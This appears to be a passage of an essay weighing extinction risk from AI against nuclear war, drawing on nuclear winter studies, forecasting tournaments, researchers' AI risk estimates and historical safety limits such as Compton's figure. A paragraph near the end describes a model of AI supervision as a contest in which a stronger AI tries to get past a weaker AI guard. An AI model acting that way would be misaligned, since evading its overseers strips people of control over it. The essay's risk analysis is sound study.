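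Still, Snow was wrong to be certain, and others since have also been far too pessimistic. In 2007 Richard Garwin put the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism at 20%. If he had been right, the chance of no attack in the next 19 years would have been 1.4%. Forecasting studies have often found that specialists overestimate the chance of the disasters they study, and in the survey by Williams and colleagues the median expert's figure was five times the median superforecaster's. It is therefore reasonable to lower a specialist's estimate. Dividing Hellman's 1% by five gives 0.2%, which is still four times the break-even rate in the deterrence example.

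The failure of the boldest predictions is also weak evidence against more moderate ones. If the annual risk is 1%, a given decade has about a 90% chance of passing without nuclear war. The experts surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, so they were not proved wrong when none happened.

People who cite Snow against warnings about AI face the same limit. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at just over 10%, which implies that humanity will probably survive. If it does, that will be only slight evidence that he was wrong. A forecaster who says AI will certainly kill everyone by a given year makes a claim like Snow's, and survival past that year would refute it.

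## How probable extinction is, from nuclear war and from AI

In a large nuclear war, explosions, fire and radiation would kill people in and near the targets. Hunger might then kill many more, including people in countries that no missile had hit. The explosions could not reach everyone, so whether nuclear war could end the species depends mostly on how severe the hunger would be.

### From burning cities to famine

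The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain and little vertical mixing. The soot there blocks sunlight, so the land cools and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Harvests then fail, and people go hungry. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, examines each of these steps.

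Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made the idea of nuclear winter famous in 1983 with an article in *Science*. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, smoke could cut average sunlight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons dropped on large cities might bring months of freezing weather. In a companion article, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

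The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or warmth from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They judged the 1983 model's apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable, though they still expected serious damage to farming.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modeled how soot from a nuclear war could cause famine. They ran a climate model for each of six possible amounts of soot, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Four of the six cases appear below.

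| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

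To get the last column, Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can about 1,900 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. In the worst case, crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. The researchers left out emergency measures that would save lives, such as planting hardier crops. But they also assumed that each country distributes its remaining food efficiently, which a badly damaged government might not manage.

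### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The amount of soot is the most disputed number in the chain. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, re-examined the smallest war in the table. They simulated the explosion, the fire and the rising smoke in detail, using a suburb of Atlanta to represent the target. They calculated that 100 such explosions would put only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with 5 million in the table, and that the effect on the climate would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

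Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen, who helped produce the higher figures, replied that an American suburb contains far less fuel than a crowded South Asian city, and that the simulation was too short for a firestorm to develop. Reisner's group tried denser fuel and stood by its conclusion. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel. When there was little, the smoke stayed low and rain removed it, but when there was plenty, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the climate for several years.

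Real fires give some support to each side. In 1991 hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells burned for months, and Sagan had warned that the fires might disrupt the climate across much of Asia. The smoke never reached the stratosphere in significant amounts, and the disruption did not occur. In 2017, however, smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and caused the smoke to rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Neither case shows how much of a burning city's soot would reach the stratosphere.

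The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and put no number on the cooling or the deaths. It thought the fires and their smoke were among the least certain steps, along with how societies would respond. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in 1945, rubble burns differently from standing buildings, and researchers do not know how much soot rain would remove on the way up. Uncertainty accumulates because the amount of soot is a product of several uncertain quantities:

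soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of the five factors could easily be half or double the best guess, the product could be as much as 32 times too high or too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be about fivefold.

The committee also criticised the wars that earlier researchers had modelled. Many had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist, and some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four cases for future studies: 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single explosion, with a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. The largest of these has fewer than half as many warheads as Xia's largest war.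 At the study's launch, the Academies urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

That is good advice for planning for the most likely kinds of nuclear war, but it is less helpful for estimating the chance of extinction, which comes almost entirely from the extreme cases. Congress had also excluded radioactive fallout from the committee's task, so even a complete answer to its questions would not cover everything that might kill the survivors.

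### Why billions of deaths would fall short of extinction

In Xia's worst case, about a billion of the original 6.7 billion people are still alive at the end of the second year. To cause extinction, the war's effects would then have to kill virtually all of them too. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe can cause extinction only if it kills people across the whole range of environments they live in and leaves any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People's ability to understand the threat and respond to it also has to fail.

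Famine is unlikely to kill everyone, because as people die, the survivors have more food each. Stores that would feed a country's whole population for four months would feed a tenth of it for more than three years. The cold after a nuclear war would also be uneven. In Xia's models, Australia's wheat does comparatively well even after the largest war, so Australians could feed themselves while most of the northern hemisphere starved, though they might have to cope with very large numbers of refugees.

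Collapse could still lead to extinction indirectly. The survivors might be scattered in groups too small to last, with no way to reach one another. A second disaster, such as an epidemic or a biological weapon released in the same war, might kill people who had survived the famine. If civilisation never recovered, humanity would also face later droughts, diseases and eruptions with much weaker defences. But people lived through an ice age in small bands with stone tools, so losing modern technology would not by itself cause extinction.

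The best reason not to put the chance of extinction at zero is that nuclear war may also have effects nobody has thought of. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until nearly forty years after Hiroshima, and the National Academies committee found little research on the poisonous gases and particles that burning cities would release. The known effects are very unlikely to cause extinction, even after a war that killed most of humanity.

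### Forecasters who estimated both risks

The risks from nuclear war and AI are easiest to compare when the same person has estimated both, as Ord did in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He gave nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and AI that does not share human values a 1 in 10 chance. Both figures include permanent collapse and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as well as extinction. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the nuclear figure were three times too low and the AI figure three times too high, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as high.

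The largest attempt at such a comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years counted as a catastrophe, and a population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The table gives the median forecast of the chance of each by 2100.

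| Forecasters | Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.1% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. The difference comes from the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, shown in the last column. If these medians are a fair guide, the superforecasters thought about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would end in extinction, and the nuclear experts thought one in fifteen would. For AI, both groups put the share at roughly one in four or five. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the gap is too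 large for the method alone to explain.

The teams' written explanations support this reading for nuclear war. Forecasters pointed out that most targets are in the northern hemisphere and an attacker would have no reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. They disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause it, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few suspected that researchers had produced frightening models because they were campaigning for arms control, though one team noted that frightening results might equally have led them to campaign.

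Experts' estimates were about seven times as high as superforecasters' for both dangers. Yet both groups rated extinction from AI a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. This similarity may be partly a coincidence, since different experts answered the two questions and only 13 were nuclear specialists. The superforecasters' ratio is more meaningful because they answered both questions.

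Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, so they placed more than four-fifths of the century's risk after 2050. They also expected 11 countries to have the bomb by 2050, two more than today. Averaged over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate is about one chance in 100,000 a year, and the experts' 0.55% is about one in 14,000. The median member of the public gave 2% by 2100, 27 times the superforecasters' figure.

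### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health listed 17 dangers. It said that two of them, nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI (for instance, to make new biological weapons), had "extinction potential" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). The commission thought both improbable. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to strike this century. It also left out "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

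The report carries the authority of a leading medical journal, but *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces its probabilities to the 2022 tournament. The 0.4% and 3% for AI are the figures in the table above, so citing the commission and the tournament as two sources counts one set of forecasts twice. The forecasts covered extinction from AI in general, including from a system that escaped human control, whereas the commission was writing only about people who misuse AI.

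The commission measured its other 15 threats in years of healthy life lost. Obesity is by far the largest of them, with about 23 billion years that better policy could save by 2100. For comparison, if about 8.2 billion people have 40 years left on average, killing all of them would mean losing roughly 330 billion years of life. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.3 billion years, and a 3% chance is about 10 billion, less than half the figure for obesity. The extinction figures leave out all later generations.

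### AI estimates before and after 2025

The people who gave those figures in 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median was about 50%, a difference that mostly reflects who attended.

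*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom from AI, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that many of them gave no time frame and meant different things by "doom". For example, the 46% it lists for Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in those ten years, which need not mean extinction, at 20%.

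These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has improved much faster than many forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach it by then. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and moves more of the danger into the next few years. It does not necessarily raise the risk for the whole century, because someone who already expected very powerful AI by 2100 may now just expect it sooner.

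The newest figures come from people who work at AI laboratories. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade in reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the 10% as the risk without proper safeguards and says that Hubinger considers current risks low, but the sentence Hubinger posted contains no condition about safeguards.

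Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, without giving a time frame, and called it "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

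Hubinger's figure works out to about 1% a year, and the AI experts' 3% by 2100 to about 0.04% a year. His estimate of the annual risk over the coming decade is therefore more than 25 times their average through 2100. Some of that gap may reflect events since 2022, and some surely reflects selection. People who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety, and Palisade Research, an advocacy group, collected Nanda's statement and others like it to share such worries with the public. Nobody polled a random sample of these companies' staff. The statements are good evidence that some well-informed people are sincerely worried, but they can't show what the typical AI researcher now believes.

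### What such numbers are worth

The engineer Jake Gold thinks figures like Hubinger's do more harm than good. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public takes a senior scientist's "10%" for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

He is right about the record, but the record for nuclear extinction is no better. Researchers have almost no evidence about its last step, from the collapse of civilisation to the death of the last survivors. With AI, researchers can measure how capable systems are and how often those systems misbehave in tests, but they have almost no evidence about the step from there to a system that defeats humanity. The earlier steps of the nuclear estimate have firmer support, which justifies more confidence in it but doesn't justify accepting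 it as science while dismissing the AI estimate as guesswork.

Experts also disagree widely, especially about AI. Before the tournament, other researchers' estimates of the chance that nuclear war would destroy humanity over roughly a century ranged from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300, though they defined the event in different ways. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, excluding seven participants, ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000.

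Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their reasons. Afterwards, the worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The institute checked 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. Even if one group had clearly done better on questions about the next three years, it might have no special insight into extinction. Waiting won't settle the matter either, because surviving the century is only 1.11 times as likely if the risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

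People's answers are also unstable. In the 2023 survey, some researchers answered a version of the question that covered only disasters caused by a failure to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for disasters caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. The tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled people towards that number. Few people have much sense of the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%. Nuclear forecasts could be distorted in the same ways.

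The result can also depend on whether the answers are combined using the median or the mean. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 40%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 4%. The median fairly describes what the group believes. But a government with no reason to trust any one of the ten more than another should plan for something closer to 4%. Most published comparisons, including the tournament's, use medians, so they give little weight to the most worried forecasters.

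For all these reasons, a single figure such as 0.4% or 10% is unreliable. The ratio of one person's estimate for AI to their estimate for nuclear war is more reliable, because a forecaster who habitually gives numbers ten times too low will probably do so for both dangers, which leaves the ratio unchanged. But an error in only one estimate still distorts the ratio. It may be too low if a superforecaster underestimated how fast AI would improve, or too high if they absorbed the fears of AI specialists.

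### Whether tolerance of the smaller risk covers the larger

Ord puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI. If anything like that ratio is right, the argument for calm is flawed, because its case for accepting the AI risk relies on people having accepted a much smaller one. This is a flaw even if accepting the nuclear risk was entirely reasonable, just as a patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has not agreed to one with a 1 in 10 chance.

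Even a ratio well below a hundred would undermine the premise that AI is no more dangerous than nuclear war. In the tournament, the ratio was about five. Hubinger's 10% for the next decade is over 200 times the nuclear experts' forecast for the years to 2050, which comes to about 0.04% a decade, though the two sources used very different methods. The premise would hold only if AI's chance of causing extinction this century were no higher than about 0.07%, using the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war, or 0.55%, using the nuclear experts'.

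Some forecasters do put it that low, but they can then be calm about extinction from AI without any help from the nuclear record.

A defender of the argument might also say that people in the Cold War put up with a danger they believed to be much greater than 0.55%, and perhaps as large as the one Hubinger describes. In the 1980s there were more than five times as many warheads as now, Schell had written that nobody could rule out extinction, and eminent biologists agreed with him. But most people who expected to die in a nuclear war were not estimating the chance that it would kill everyone. And if they did overestimate that chance, humanity's survival shows only that the smaller, real risk was bearable.

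The nuclear precedent applies better to AI catastrophes that would leave survivors than to extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause such a catastrophe, so a person who cares only about deaths on that scale could consistently tolerate both dangers or neither.

If all these numbers are worthless, as the remaining reply holds, nobody can say whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war. The argument for calm would then fail, because it depends on the claim that AI is no more dangerous. Someone who had no idea whether the chance of extinction from AI was 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and weighted each equally, would estimate an average risk of about 2.8%, nearly all of it from the 10% figure. The same reasoning raises the nuclear estimate, but the evidence about survivors keeps the highest plausible figure for nuclear extinction much lower. Lowering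 the AI figure in the same way would require evidence that people could survive, or regain control, after an advanced system had turned against them.

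## Whether anyone set a limit on acceptable risk

People may tolerate a risk because they have judged it small enough, or because nobody has asked how small it should be. The argument for calm, that living with the nuclear danger was reasonable, depends on someone having made that judgement. Scientists and officials have said a few times how much risk they would accept, but mostly for dangers other than nuclear war.

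### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere through nuclear fusion. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can react and release energy. If a bomb started such reactions, and they produced enough heat to start more, they might spread around the world and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to go and tell Arthur Compton, the physicist he then reported to. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did some calculations and found the idea incredibly unlikely. He recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

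The fullest version of the argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three had to guess, as *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains. They therefore chose assumptions that made ignition easier than it was likely to be, and checked whether the reaction would still die out.

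They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release a large amount of energy, and that all of this energy would stay in the air as heat. They then worked out how much energy the hot air would lose. At such temperatures electrons break free of their atoms and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. For each temperature the three physicists calculated

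safety factor = energy lost / energy produced

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops. The factor falls as the temperature rises, but its lowest value is about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the margin was 1.6. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, which is 100,000 times lower. The bomb would also have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, because the reaction products would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. By the report's figures, that would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

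LA-602 nevertheless ends by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. That support came in the 1950s, when researchers at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, measured the reaction and found it less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1975 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory used a computer model to test again whether a bomb could make the air burn. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that even with a 375-megaton explosion and greatly exaggerated reaction rates, the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

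### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published a magazine article about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the important passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that slavery under the Nazis was better than the risk of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

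When another scientist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote.

Bethe is almost certainly right that no calculation produced a probability just under three in a million. LA-602 contains no probability, and nobody can turn its safety factor into one without guessing how likely the assumptions are to be wrong. But Compton could have told Buck that he would have stopped the project at such a figure. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that he probably did set this limit, since he lived for three years after her article appeared and never disputed it. That is weak evidence, because people often leave magazine articles uncorrected. Bethe thought Compton had never seen the calculations. According to Wiescher and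 Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer agreed more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. That sounds more like a demand for a firm answer than for a probability.

It is therefore unclear whether Compton had a numerical limit during the war or only described one to Buck many years later. Retellings have added to the confusion. Horgan, for example, gives the odds as one in three million, nine times lower than Buck's figure.

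The limit, if real, was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and AI Impacts calculates that a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. Compton's comparison with Nazi rule also no longer applied by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The public knew nothing about the question until after the war.

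A very small calculated probability also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point in 2010 about scientific arguments that a disaster is almost impossible. The total risk is

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that the physicists had missed something important, and a 1% chance that the air would ignite if they had. Even if ignition was impossible when their reasoning was correct, the total risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Before the Castle Bravo test, American weapon designers did miss a reaction in one form of lithium, which made the explosion much larger than they expected. The case against ignition was much stronger than their prediction for Castle Bravo, because it relied on a large margin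 instead of an exact answer.

### How safe a single bomb had to be

The US armed forces set much clearer limits on the chance that one of their own weapons would explode by accident. In 1955 an Army office studied the major American disasters of the previous fifty years and matched each to a nuclear explosion that would do similar damage. It reasoned that the country had survived those disasters, so it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. The Army study does not seem to be public, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) gives its results. These are the limits for peacetime.

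| Size of accidental explosion | Acceptable number a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |

The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons, so the Army was prepared to accept an accident of that size about once in 500 years.

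Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, tried to reconstruct the reasoning. He starts from roughly 500 American deaths a year in natural disasters. For accidents with the largest bombs to cause as many deaths on average, one explosion would have to kill 50 million people, which he rightly calls ridiculous. But the 1957 study mentions that the peacetime limits were only about a tenth of the actual disaster rate. With that correction, the implied toll is 5 million, which is conceivable for a huge bomb in the largest American city.

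A more basic weakness in the Army's inference is that surviving one kind of disaster does not make another acceptable. The 1957 study itself said that people would regard an earthquake as unavoidable but blame the armed forces for a nuclear accident. It also warned that someone might mistake an accident for an enemy attack and retaliate. But its calculations cover only the damage from a single explosion and leave out the possibility that an accident would start a war.

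Designers needed a limit for each weapon, not for the whole country. The 1957 study used this formula:

P = A × L / N

Here P is the acceptable chance that one weapon explodes by accident during its service life, A is the acceptable number of accidents a year, L is the service life in years and N is the number of weapons. For example, with 2,000 weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons that each lasted ten years, P would be 0.002 × 10 / 2,000, or one in 100,000.

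The study recommended designing each weapon to have at most a one in 10 million chance of accidental explosion during its time in the stockpile, counting every cause, including sabotage and human error. Looser limits applied if that goal would make a weapon militarily unusable. The limit was one in 50,000 for a weapon of more than 10 kilotons that was ready for use. At that limit, a thousand such weapons would have about a 2% chance of at least one accidental explosion during their service lives. The study guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidents as faulty parts, though it said that little was known about human error.

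*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND report, was more practical. It proposed locks on the weapons, of the kind Kennedy ordered four years later, and more use of sensors that would prevent a weapon from firing unless they detected signs of an authorised launch or drop.

Accidents did more than studies to tighten the limits. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. Each carried four hydrogen bombs. There was no nuclear explosion, but both crashes scattered radioactive material. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the civilian agency that built the weapons, set new requirements. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes what became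 known as the Walske criteria:

- In normal storage and use, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion per warhead lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead exposure or accident.

Both limits apply before the warhead receives the signal that prepares it for arming. Any nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT counts as an explosion. The limit for normal conditions is one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime. With 30,000 warheads, roughly the size of the American arsenal at the time, that allows a chance of about one in 33,000 that any of them explodes during its lifetime. If the limit had been one in a billion per warhead per year, the total over thirty years would have been thirty times as high.

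Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety systems, changed the design because making each part a little more reliable would not have met these limits.

They enclosed the parts needed for detonation behind barriers that keep out stray electricity, with switches called stronglinks that block outside power even in a severe accident. The switches respond only to a signal unlike anything that a fire, lightning or ordinary wiring would produce. Other essential parts, called weaklinks, are designed to stop working in a fire before the heat destroys the barriers, which should leave the bomb unable to explode.

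They also placed independent safety devices in series. If each of two devices fails in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one accident in a million. This also makes testing more practical, because engineers can test each device separately. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a device fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. For one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials, far more than the number of weapons anyone will build.

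The arithmetic depends heavily on the two devices' failures being unrelated. If one accident in 100,000 disabled both devices at once, the chance of an explosion would be about eleven times the limit. Nobody can prove by testing that such accidents are rarer than that, so the figure of one in a million is partly a judgement about the design. But to meet the limit, engineers still had to find possible causes of an explosion and block them.

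### No known limit on nuclear war

No government is known to have published a limit on the chance that deterrence fails. Hellman looked for earlier work on the question and found almost none, so he applied the Army's method himself. If an all-out war would kill 100 million Americans and the acceptable average is 500 deaths a year, the risk of war should not exceed one in 200,000 a year. The Army's tenfold reduction for peacetime would lower the limit to one in 2 million. Hellman estimates the actual risk at about 1% a year, which is 2,000 times the higher limit. He does not endorse the Army's method. If a nuclear war might cause extinction, the limit would have to be lower still.

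The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations, does have numerical goals. In 1986 it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. It also uses a guideline that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

| Danger | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead explodes in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | Per warhead lifetime |
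| Warhead explodes in a fire or crash | 1 in 1 million | Per warhead, per accident |
| Serious damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| First atomic test ignites the atmosphere | About 3 in 1 million, if Buck is right | For the test |
| Nuclear deterrence fails | None known | |

The table shows that American officials set strict limits on the risk of one bomb exploding by accident, but apparently none on the risk of a war in which thousands might explode. Its entries use different units, so they can't be ranked against each other.

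Governments have understandable reasons not to set a limit on the risk of war. A laboratory can redesign a bomb, but no single government controls the chance of war, which also depends on its rivals. A published limit would be awkward for a government whose strategy relies on some danger, as Schelling thought deterrence did. If the limit were 0.1% a year and a crisis pushed the risk to 5%, the government might have to back down, and an opponent who knew the limit could exploit it. Kennedy kept the blockade of Cuba in place even though he reportedly thought the odds of war were high.

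No government is known to have set a limit on the annual risk of nuclear war and confirmed that the actual risk was below it. Governments can judge a risk worth running without putting a number on it, and Kavka and Nye argued carefully for doing so. But without such a limit, the long tolerance of nuclear risk provides no standard for judging the risk from AI.

### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, and to do so before building it. This probability is called the "Compton constant", after the calculation Compton is supposed to have made for the atomic bomb. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* summarises the proposal, which first appeared in The Guardian.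 Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, politicians would find it harder to ignore the danger.

He and three students had published a paper that supports a figure of about 90%. They treat supervision as a contest between a weaker AI guard and a stronger AI that tries to get past it, and they rate both like chess players. Under the standard chess formula, a player 400 rating points behind can expect to win about 9% of games, and a player 100 points behind about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on how far a superintelligence would outclass its guards, which nobody has measured. Losing one contest also need not mean losing control for good, if people can notice the failure and respond. The calculation helps show which quantities matter, but it is much further from a reliable estimate than LA-602 was.

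Tegmark's Compton constant is an estimate of the risk, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit. A company could report a Compton constant of 5% and still build the system unless somebody had decided beforehand that 5% was too high.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks AI developers should have the same burden of proof as nuclear plant operators, who must convince a regulator that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely before starting a reactor. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, a little more than 1% a year, is about a hundred times the American guideline for damage to a reactor core. A damaged core may kill nobody, so a limit for extinction should be far stricter.

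Other physicists have argued about how strict such a limit should be. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory near New York might create a form of matter that would destroy the earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was at most two in 100 million and called this a safe bound. Adrian Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed an expected 120 deaths, and that no laboratory would be allowed to run an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from accepted limits for radiation, he proposed that the risk of destroying the earth be kept below one in a quadrillion a year, and much lower if future generations count. A second group of physicists first wrote of "a comfortable margin of error", then removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

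AI Impacts looked for similar limits for AI in 2023 and found very few. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of up to 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is almost 7,000 times Compton's figure and, with eight billion people alive, an expected loss of 160 million lives. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have since calculated much higher acceptable risks under some assumptions, but they were exploring models, and neither speaks for a company or a government.

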